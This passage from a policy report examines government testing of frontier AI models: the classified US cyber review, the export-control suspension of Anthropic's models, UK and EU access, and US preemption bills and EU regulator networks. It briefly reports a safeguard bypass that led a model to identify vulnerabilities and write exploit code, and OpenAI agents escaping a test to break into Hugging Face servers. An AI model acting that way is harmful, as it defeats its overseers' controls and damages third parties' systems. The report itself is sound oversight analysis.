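There are good reasons to keep parts of the process secret. A developer that knew the test tasks could train a model to do badly on them or to refuse only those requests, and the tasks might help an attacker. These reasons do not apply to the participants' identities or the rules for choosing trusted partners. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) accordingly leaves the classified benchmarks and thresholds out of its request. It argues that without the rest, companies the government excludes cannot find out why, and Congress cannot oversee the programme. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US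 government should answer* proposes keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple measure of computing power or capability, so developers can tell whether the government will review their model. US export rules for computer chips already use such public measures.

### CAISI and the security agencies

The Commerce Department had already designated CAISI as the industry's main contact for testing, but the June order left Commerce only a consulting role. The order put the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of designing the benchmark and the framework. Ropes & Gray calls it significant that an intelligence agency was chosen to lead the evaluation of commercial AI. Civilian standards agencies usually publish a draft and invite comments, but the NSA's criteria will not go through that process.

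Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported in August that, with the framework complete, the White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations. Axios' sources said officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the reviews, with no single office in charge.

CAISI still has its own agreements and continues to test models. In June it examined Fable 5's original safeguards and the improved ones that Anthropic built during its dispute with the government. CAISI's remit is also wider than the order's, since its agreements concern capabilities and risks relevant to national security in general, while the NSA's benchmark measures hacking ability. A model that is dangerous for another reason might therefore go to CAISI without counting as "covered".

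The two routes overlap in testing models for hacking. A developer could give CAISI a version without safeguards under its agreement and the same version to the NSA under the order. The agencies can avoid running the same test twice if they share methods and results, and the order requires them to consult one another. It is not public whether the framework requires them to share results.

### How the export-control order blocked foreign access

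Export controls let the US government override a developer's decision to share a model abroad. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a directive barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were and including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Protect Democracy, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply, and the government had never before used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model.

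The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic ran those tests itself and was a party to the dispute. Still, the comparison is the right one to make, because a bypass adds little danger if it unlocks only what anyone can already get from another model.

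The earlier voluntary tests did not protect Anthropic from this order. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but a different part of the government restricted the model three days after launch. A developer does not receive clearance by submitting a model for testing, so the government can still act on new evidence or reassess old evidence.

The controls ended in stages. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme giving selected organisations Mythos models for cyber defence, were still waiting for Mythos 5 at that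 point.

Anthropic announced the end of the controls and its new commitments to government testers in the same post. It does not describe the commitments as a condition for returning its models to the market, but a company whose newest products are unavailable has reason to offer more than it otherwise would. The commitments are therefore weak evidence of what developers will agree to without pressure.

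The directive, as Anthropic described it, also covered foreign testing institutes. Anthropic mentioned no exemption in its statements for AISI, which had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. AISI therefore probably lost access to both models along with everyone else, unless it had a separate, undisclosed arrangement. Any loss was temporary, because AISI was running Mythos 5 by 25 July. The suspension still raised concerns in Britain about over-reliance on American technology, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

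A similar order could clash with EU law. If the Commission demanded access to a model under Article 92 while US export controls barred foreigners from accessing it, the developer would have to disobey one or the other. It could argue that it should not have to pay an EU fine for a refusal that US law required, but the Commission would still lack access to the model.

### British and European access after June

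Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times' account that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no public explanation. British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American AI companies. In ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI continued to work with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week.

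The Astra test shows that the August framework had not shut British testers out altogether. The Next Web suggested that Anthropic's next launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. Kelly, citing Politico, wrote that the White House asked both companies later that month to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. If that account is accurate, the British problem goes beyond one company's decision about one model, although the request was only for a delay.

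The framework may affect who tests first even without such requests. Axios reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could count as "trusted partners". If AISI qualified, it would receive a covered model only after the American review, which can take up to 30 days. If not, it would have to rely on its own agreement with the developer, and the order has no provision on how the two arrangements fit together.

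ENISA had to negotiate for much longer. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* describes the process. Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA to get access, and Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a public hearing, citing short notice. In June, the company agreed in principle to give ENISA access. On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, about five months after the first model was announced.

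The American export controls may explain part of the delay, but they ended on 30 June, and ENISA waited another ten weeks. During that wait, on 2 August, the Commission's enforcement powers began, and the Commission had said it would seek access to models if necessary. The prospect of a formal demand may have helped ENISA, but the Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement. ENISA obtained the model through talks, and the power to compel access belongs to the Commission, so The Next Web overstates the AI Act's role when it presents the outcome as an early example of the Act at work.

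OpenAI moved much faster, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. But ENISA was testing a model already in public use, whereas AISI had examined it before release.

| Model | First release | UK institute | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 June, to selected partners | Helped test the safeguards of its sister model, Fable 5, before launch; running Mythos 5 by 25 July | Testing by 10 September |
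| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to approved partners | Reportedly no access before release | No access when the Mythos 5 tests began |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September, to the public | Tested before release | Access within about a week of release |

Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, so outsiders cannot tell whether ENISA is testing the underlying model's full abilities or a version with some protections on. It is also unclear what would happen if ENISA found a serious problem, since only the Commission could order Anthropic to change or withdraw the model.

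### The case for and against voluntary access

Voluntary access can be fast. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, when the Commission might have had no right to demand access. Even for a model already on the market, an agreement can skip the steps that Article 92 requires of the Commission. But the speed depends on the developer's willingness, as ENISA's five-month wait for a Mythos model shows.

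Developers may also be more candid when testing is voluntary. Their engineers can point testers to weaknesses that an outsider would not know to ask about, and may do so more readily when the testing body cannot fine them. In an example from outside government, OpenAI invited two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate after its agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and published their analysis on 26 August, roughly six weeks after the incident, according to Protect Democracy's complaint. However, OpenAI chose the investigators itself and already had a public incident to explain.

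The June export controls weaken the argument that developers in the United States will be more candid with a testing body that cannot punish them. CAISI cannot punish a developer, but the export-control bureau in the same department can take the developer's model off the market. Although the information that led to the June directive came from Amazon's researchers rather than a government test, a cautious company might now think harder about what it shows CAISI.

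Agreements can also protect trade secrets and dangerous information. The June order calls for measures to protect confidentiality and intellectual property and to reduce the risk of insiders leaking a model. The framework's storage rules and access logs would help enforce them. Developers are right to insist on such terms, because a stolen copy of a model without its safeguards could do great harm. Regulators that compel access by law can be bound to secrecy too.

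The clearest weakness of voluntary agreements is that a developer can refuse. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said after the Mythos 5.1 report that an institute relying on volunteered models "has no teeth", and called for mandatory testing. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, was worried about safety more broadly, because he considers AISI's overall capacity greater than CAISI's. If he is right, a developer that goes only to CAISI, the American centre, misses testing by the stronger institute. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change expects more such cases as the US government comes to treat its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

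Selective access can also favour some companies over others. Large American developers saw the August framework, and some commented on the draft, while companies without an invitation had to guess what it contained. The trusted partners that receive a model early gain time to defend their systems and build products on the model. Until the selection rules are public, a competitor the government leaves out cannot tell whether it was excluded for security reasons or because of favouritism.

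A voluntary tester may have no duty to publish. AISI chose to report its findings on Mythos Preview and its failure to contain agents in July, while the NSA's benchmark results are classified. Anthropic benefits from being free to decide who sees its models, but in its June statement it said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Later that month it asked for rules that apply equally to all leading developers. Congress would have to write those rules, and some of the bills already before it include mandatory testing.

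## How US federal law could displace state rules on model testing

The main federal bills on auditing and testing AI models would also override some state laws. California, New York and Illinois already regulate the companies that develop the most capable models, but Congress has not passed a comparable law. The effect of an override would depend on its wording and on whether a federal body is ready to take over when the state rules lapse.

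### How preemption works

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can write a clause describing the state laws it wants to displace, which is called express preemption. Even without such a clause, a court can find that a state law conflicts with a federal scheme, which is called implied preemption.

A federal rule can be a floor or a ceiling. Suppose a federal law gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while a state gives them 72 hours. The state can keep its stricter deadline if the federal one is a floor, but developers in that state have 15 days if it is a ceiling. A ceiling can also block state rules on matters where federal law requires nothing.

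The words that trigger preemption determine how many state laws it reaches. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, compares three versions:

- A clause on laws "relating to" AI would reach any state law with a connection or a reference to it.
- A clause on laws "specifically regulating" AI development, the wording of a June 2026 draft bill, would reach fewer laws. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase, so there is no firm precedent for its meaning.
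- The CAN-SPAM Act, a federal law on commercial email, preempts a state law that "expressly regulates" the subject. This reaches only laws that name the subject in their own text.

A state law banning the sale of chatbots built on untested models would relate to model development, because developers would have to arrange tests before selling anything. But it would not expressly regulate development, because its text would mention only sales. Whether it specifically regulates development would depend on whether a court goes by the law's text or its effect.

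In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court judged a state sales ban by its effect on slaughterhouses. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. (Bullock mistakenly says the ban covered meat from pigs raised inhumanely.) The Court held that federal law displaced the ban because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Otherwise, a state could impose any rule it liked on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in any other way.

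By the same reasoning, a court would probably treat the chatbot ban as a rule about development. Bullock points out that courts have read clauses in energy, clean air and aviation law the same way, though he grants that those clauses were broader than the one in the June draft. The word "specifically" must exclude something, but no court has yet ruled on what it excludes.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

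California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have largely the same design. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, they apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce the risk that a model contributes to many deaths or huge property damage. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

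| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Enacted | Enacted; audit rules not yet in effect in July 2026 |
| Testing and disclosure | Safety framework, and a report on each new model with its risk assessments | Largely the same | Largely the same |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required for large developers |
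| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations |

None of these laws lets a state agency test a model, so the states learn only what developers choose to test and what they report about the results. Bullock says that Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. New York's Department of Financial Services can write more detailed rules, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as rigorously as the federal Commerce Department could.

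Illinois goes further by requiring an audit, but it sets only general standards for the auditor, whom the developer pays. The auditor examines how the company manages risk and whether it follows its own framework. Unlike a pre-deployment evaluation, an audit need not include new tests of a particular model before its release.

### Attempts to override state law without a federal replacement

The first big attempt to displace state rules was a clause in the 2025 budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, without replacing those laws with federal rules. Negotiators shortened the period to five years, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

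President Trump then issued Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, objected that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He is right that the order cannot repeal them. The task force has to persuade a court that a state law breaches the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute.

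The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has tried to use implied preemption. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be preempted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement does not bind the courts, but a judge could find its reasoning persuasive. By the end of November, neither the FTC's theory nor the task force appeared to have led to a ruling.

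A lawsuit can weaken a state law without a ruling. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the state rewrote the act before any court ruled. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. EPIC says it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The original act was already controversial in Colorado, so the suits may not have been decisive.

CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill because it said the bill risked fragmenting regulation, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The executive branch can make it harder for states to keep their AI laws, but only Congress can override those laws as a class, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

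### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in early June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the moratorium, the draft proposed a federal regime to replace the state laws it would displace.

The draft would make CAISI, the federal centre that now tests models by agreement, into something close to a regulator. CAISI would leave NIST, receive $100 million a year and license private auditors called independent verification organisations (IVOs). A large developer would have to hire an IVO within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The IVO would check whether the developer complied with the law and whether its measures against catastrophic risk were adequate, with access to unredacted records.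 CAISI could order extra audits, for example after a serious incident. A separate government programme for testing models would stay voluntary.

States could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. They could still enforce generally applicable laws, as well as rules on "post-deployment activities". The draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, and expressly includes evaluating the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. The ban would therefore cover state rules on pre-deployment testing.

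The states would keep a role in enforcement. In a paper on the draft, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) compared the arrangement to the Clean Air Act and the federal law on children's online privacy. State attorneys general could choose to receive the confidential reports and could sue developers alongside the federal attorney general. If a federal administration lost interest, the states could still enforce the federal standard, but they could not raise it.

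Bullock thinks the draft contains the best federal framework so far but would still do more harm than good. He likes the framework mainly because it lets the Commerce Department write detailed rules. The department could set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, which would deal with cases like xAI's, and CAISI could revoke a lax auditor's licence. Illinois's law allows neither. Bullock also argues that serious national security risks would need a federal response in any case, and that the government cannot build the necessary expertise in a few days or months once a crisis begins.

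He also found a gap in the framework. CAISI could penalise a developer for hiring no auditor or withholding its records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice. Trahan's office signalled that it might fix this.

His main objection is to the preemption clause, which would remove far more than the three state laws the framework replaces. He expects it to displace Colorado's rewritten act, for instance, and a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child abuse material. It might also displace state laws on chatbots and children, if companies could comply only by changing how they train a model. He worries even more about the laws states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as the risks grow. The three-year limit partly addresses this objection, since the states would regain their powers unless Congress extended the ban. But three years may be too long to wait. Trahan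 said she was prompted to support the draft by Anthropic's first Mythos model, which the company had announced only two months earlier.

Bullock would accept "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress displaces state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports only where it creates strong federal ones. The bill that followed came close to this approach.

### The FRONTIER Act and its November revision

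Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four other sponsors from both parties, and the House sent it to two committees, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records. The text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of information about catastrophic risks
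- audits and other outside assessments of those risks
- reports of safety incidents.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. States could still pass laws to protect children, regulate the organisations that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. This change won over the consumer group Public Knowledge, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, still objected to the preemption and the lack of a channel for whistleblowers.

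The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers existing laws. California could argue that the duties in SB 53 are not new, because developers already have them. But the clause bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names the Californian, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets.

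The preemption clause also covers some developers that the federal audit duty does not. An annual audit would be compulsory only for a developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over the previous three years. A company that trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold but spent less than $1 billion would not need a federal audit, and no state could require one for catastrophic risks. Assessments by a licensed IVO would apply only to developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period.

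Timing could create a second gap. The clause has no start date of its own, so it would presumably apply from enactment, and unlike the clause in the June draft, it would not expire. The federal requirements would take longer to apply. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the rules for licensing IVOs, and large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks and hire their first auditor. During that year, California could not enforce its own framework rule, even though no federal one yet applied. If the Commerce Department missed its deadlines, the state rules would remain suspended. The June draft had a similar weakness, since up to a year of its three-year ban could pass before the first audit.

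Congress could close this gap by delaying preemption until the federal rules were in force. Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal law. She published a summary of a revised bill with this provision on 19 November but had not released the full text by the end of the month.

The July bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require fresh findings. The developer could get a hearing where the secretary would have to justify the provisional order, and could challenge a final order in court. An IVO that discovered such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. No other federal official, including the president,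 could restrict a model on this ground by another route, which would limit improvised measures like the June export-control order.

### The Senate talks and the November elections

Senators have discussed a bill with a similar power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters report on talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

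The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Such a bill would replace state disclosure rules with a government examination of the model, which no state has. However, the senators had published no text, and it is unclear which state laws their bill would displace.

Following the November elections, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight have become possible. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Trahan will be in the majority in the new Congress, so a federal floor is a more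 likely starting point. Obernolte, who has long favoured preemption, may not accept one. Any bill would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

### A state test before release under different federal laws

Suppose a state requires an independent laboratory to test each new frontier model for its ability to help make biological weapons. The developer must send the results to the state's attorney general before it offers the model to residents.

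The June draft would preempt the rule, because the test takes place before deployment and the draft's definition of development includes evaluation. The state could rewrite the rule as a ban on selling untested models, but *National Meat* suggests that a court would still treat it as a rule about development. A rule requiring the test within 30 days after release might fare better, because a developer could comply without changing how it builds or approves the model. The clause would therefore push states toward testing after deployment, when the results can no longer delay the release.

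The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July would have the same effect on this rule. It would bar state rules on several subjects, including outside evaluations of catastrophic risk and even requirements to give an evaluator access to the model. A state test for content that promotes self-harm among children would be much more likely to survive, since the bill expressly protects laws on harm to minors.

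Under a federal floor, the state could probably keep its rule if federal law required only an annual audit, because testing every model before release appears to protect people better than checking the company's procedures once a year. But if federal law required a licensed assessor and the state accepted any independent laboratory, the state would test earlier with a possibly weaker tester, and somebody would have to decide which law was "more protective". Broadband Breakfast raised this question about Trahan's revision, and the revision's summary did not answer it.

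The method of comparison also affects existing laws. If a court compared whole statutes, California's SB 53 might count as weaker than the federal law because it requires no audit. SB 53 could then lapse on the day the federal law was enacted, a year before the stronger federal duties took effect. Comparing the laws duty by duty, and only once the federal duty was in force, would avoid this gap.

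Without a federal law on model testing, a state could enforce its own testing rule unless a court struck it down. The Justice Department's task force might sue, perhaps arguing that the state was regulating business in the rest of the country. That argument would have some basis in fact, because a developer normally releases the same model nationwide. It would have to either finish the state's test before releasing the model anywhere or launch later in that state. One large state could therefore in effect set a testing rule for the whole country. If several states required different tests, the developer would have to pass them all.

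### One national standard or state experiment

Supporters of a single standard can point out that the model is the same in every state, so a good test in one state should serve the others. A federal tester can also use classified knowledge about weapons and hacking, which a state laboratory would struggle to obtain. The federal government also has far more staff, money and experience in writing complex rules than any state.

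Preemption supporters' best-known figure comes from CCIA's chief economist, who estimated in November 2025 that the federal government would gain about $600 billion from preemption over the years to 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. Only three states have comprehensive laws on frontier developers, so the estimate is little help in judging the cost of complying with those three. They are similar enough that one safety framework could probably satisfy them all, though the burden would grow if states began to require their own tests.

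Defenders of state laws argue that Congress has so far moved too slowly to be the only legislator. States have also given it text to copy, and parts of the June draft repeat SB 53 almost word for word. Illinois passed its audit requirement before Congress had one. If Congress had preempted state laws in 2025 through the proposed moratorium, it would have had much less experience to draw on a year later.

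They can also doubt that the federal tester will be set up. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the system, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. A critic of the June draft said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that without enough federal workers the law would be "just words on paper". Both bills would share enforcement with the states, but that helps only if the federal rules exist and are worth enforcing.

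The arguments about expertise and secrecy are reasons to build a federal tester, which Congress can do without removing state laws if it sets a floor. A ceiling would add uniformity, but that matters little while the state laws require nearly the same documents. It would matter more if several states demanded separate tests before release, because each state could then delay the same model.

### What carries over to the EU

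EU regulations such as the AI Act also apply directly in every member state and override conflicting national rules. European lawyers distinguish minimum harmonisation, which lets countries be stricter, from maximum harmonisation, which does not, much as Americans distinguish a floor from a ceiling. The EU has the same timing problem, since the Commission took over responsibility for many AI systems from national authorities in August 2026 while its own testing staff was still small.

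The EU relies on national authorities to enforce much of its law and can require member states to set them up, though many are late in doing so. A member state whose own AI rules give way to the AI Act therefore usually still enforces the EU's rules on its territory. The US federal government mostly enforces federal law through its own agencies. Under Supreme Court precedent, Congress cannot order state officials to run a federal programme, so the American bills let state attorneys general opt in. A state whose law is displaced has no part in the new regime unless Congress offers it one.

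For general-purpose models, however, the difference largely disappears, because a national authority can only ask the Commission to act. An American attorney general who opted in under the FRONTIER Act would have a stronger position, with a right to receive the audit reports and sue the developer.

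## How EU networks assign cases and whether companies choose their regulator

EU regulators divided cases among themselves long before they supervised AI models. In competition law, any well-placed authority can start a case and the Commission can take it over. In banking, the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the large banks and national authorities supervise the rest. Companies have the most influence over who supervises them in data protection, where the authority in the country of a company's main EU base leads the case and a board of all the authorities settles disputes.

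### Competition law

The European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003) lets the Commission and the national competition authorities enforce the same EU bans on cartels and on abuse of a dominant position. The European Commission's *Commission Notice on cooperation within the Network of Competition Authorities* (2004) adds detail on how they share the work:

1. A national authority that opens a case informs the Commission before its first formal investigative step or immediately afterwards. It can inform the other national authorities too.
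2. If several authorities could take the case, they normally have two months to agree who will. An authority is "well placed" if the conduct is closely linked to its territory, it can end the whole infringement, and it can gather the evidence. The Commission is particularly well placed when the conduct affects more than three member states.
3. The other authorities may then suspend their own proceedings or reject complaints about the same conduct, but they don't have to.
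4. At least 30 days before it orders a company to end an infringement, the national authority sends the Commission a summary of the case and the decision it plans to take.
5. The Commission can open its own proceedings at any stage. Under Article 11(6), the national authorities then lose their power to apply EU competition law in that case. If one of them is already working on it, the Commission must consult that authority first.

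After the first two months, the Commission will in principle take over a case under Article 11(6) only if national authorities are about to contradict each other or settled case law, if one of them is dragging out the case, if the Commission wants to set a precedent, or if the national authority does not object. The power can therefore remedy slow enforcement as well as inconsistent decisions.

Under the notice, companies have no right to have a particular authority handle their case. A cartel member that confesses in return for a lower fine has to apply to each authority separately, because an application to one does not count as an application to the others. The authorities can usually exchange confidential information, but they generally need the applicant's consent to pass on what it volunteered. A developer that volunteers a model for testing may want similar control over who sees the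 findings.

Commission investigations of cartels and dominant companies can also be slow. They take five years on average, according to Paul, Weiss' *The European Commission Focuses on Speed and Efficiency* (2025), and the Google Shopping case took more than seven. Partly for this reason, the Commission is revising Regulation 1/2003, and its public consultation closed in October 2025 (European Commission, *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*).

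### Banking

The ECB has supervised the euro area's largest banks since November 2014. Under Council Regulation 1024/2013, a bank normally comes under direct ECB supervision if it has more than €30 billion in assets. A smaller bank can also qualify if it is important to its country's economy, does a lot of cross-border business or has sought money from the euro area's rescue funds. The three most significant banks in each country normally qualify whatever their size. In total, the ECB directly supervises roughly 110 banks. National authorities supervise the others under the ECB's general guidance, but the ECB can take over direct supervision of any of them if it considers this necessary for consistent standards.

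A joint supervisory team of ECB staff and national supervisors, led by an ECB official, examines each large bank. The national supervisors contribute their knowledge of the bank, but the ECB takes the binding decisions.

A bank could try to stay just below €30 billion to keep its national supervisor. A bank that has crossed the threshold normally has to stay below it for three years in a row before the ECB returns it to national supervision. L-Bank, a German state development bank, challenged its ECB supervision in court, arguing that German supervisors could do the job well enough. The EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument in May 2019, but the bank left ECB supervision a few weeks later because EU lawmakers had exempted German development banks from the relevant banking rules. Companies that cannot choose their supervisor under existing law can still lobby for such exemptions.

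### Data protection

Under Article 56 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, the lead authority for cross-border processing of personal data is the one in the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment (GDPR.eu, *Art. 56 GDPR Competence of the lead supervisory authority*). Another authority can handle a complaint that concerns only an establishment in its own country or substantially affects only people there.

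According to the European Data Protection Board's *Article 65 FAQ* (2021), the lead authority then investigates, writes a draft decision and sends it to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it revises the draft and the others have two more weeks to object. If it does not accept the objection, it must refer the dispute to the board, on which all the national authorities sit.

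The board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority and can take a second month if the case is complex. After that, a simple majority is enough, and the chair's vote breaks a tie. The decision binds the national authorities, and the lead authority then has up to a month to issue a final decision to the company. The board also decides which authority leads if the authorities disagree.

This arrangement spares a company a separate investigation in every country. It also lets a company change its lead regulator by moving its main establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, so it had no lead authority. In February 2024 OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became responsible for European users' data, and the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) became the lead authority. Having one main regulator instead of many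 is a sufficient reason for the move, even if OpenAI never expected Ireland to be lenient.

### Ireland and the WhatsApp fine

Facebook, Apple, Google and Twitter all had their European headquarters in Ireland in 2021, so the DPC was largely responsible for enforcing the GDPR against big technology companies, as SecurityWeek explained. By that summer it had at least 28 privacy investigations open into such companies, ten of them into Facebook, according to BNN Bloomberg. Insurance Journal's *Facebook’s WhatsApp to Appeal Ireland’s €225 Million Data Privacy Fine* (2021) reported that other European regulators had criticised the DPC for taking too long and setting fines too low.

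The DPC's case against WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, shows how the board can change an outcome. The Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* gives most of the dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2018 | The DPC opens an inquiry into whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough how it used their data |
| December 2020 | It sends a draft decision to the other authorities, and eight of them object |
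| June 2021 | It refers the dispute to the board |
| July 2021 | The board instructs it to reassess and increase the fine |
| September 2021 | The DPC fines WhatsApp €225 million |
| February 2026 | The Court of Justice rules that WhatsApp can challenge the board's decision directly |

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the draft had proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, and the French, German and Dutch authorities were among those that objected. The final fine was 4.5 to 7.5 times that amount. The DPC also raised a fine on Twitter, to €450,000, after other regulators intervened, according to a Reuters report carried by Gadgets 360 (2021). In May 2023 the DPC fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €1.2 billion for transferring data to the United States, although its draft had proposed no fine.

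The board spent less than two months on the WhatsApp case, after a two-year Irish investigation. An appeal can add much more time. In *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026), more than seven years after the inquiry began, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided only whether WhatsApp could bring its case. It sent the question of whether the company broke the law back to a lower court.

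The board is less effective when the disagreement is about what to investigate. In a second WhatsApp case, the Data Protection Commission (2023) added an infringement that the board had found, fined the company €5.5 million and gave it six months to comply. The privacy group noyb, which had brought the complaints four and a half years earlier, objected that the DPC had ignored a binding instruction to examine the use of data for advertising. The DPC replied that the board could not order an independent national authority to open a broad new investigation, and challenged the instruction in court. The EU's General Court ruled against the DPC in January 2025.

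The DPC also rejects the charge that it is soft on companies. In its annual report for 2022, it pointed out that it had issued two-thirds of the fines in Europe that year. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the largest companies were in Ireland and the board had pushed up some of the fines. Later cases support the DPC better. In October 2024, for example, it fined LinkedIn €310 million, and no other authority objected to its draft decision.

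These cases show that which authority leads can affect the speed of a case and the size of the first proposed fine, but they don't show that companies moved to Ireland to get a lenient data regulator. Google and Facebook had set up there years before the GDPR began to apply in 2018, and Ireland also offered low corporate tax and an English-speaking workforce. The GDPR did give companies already in Ireland a reason to stay, but that reason is hard to separate from the others.

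### The 2025 regulation on cross-border cases

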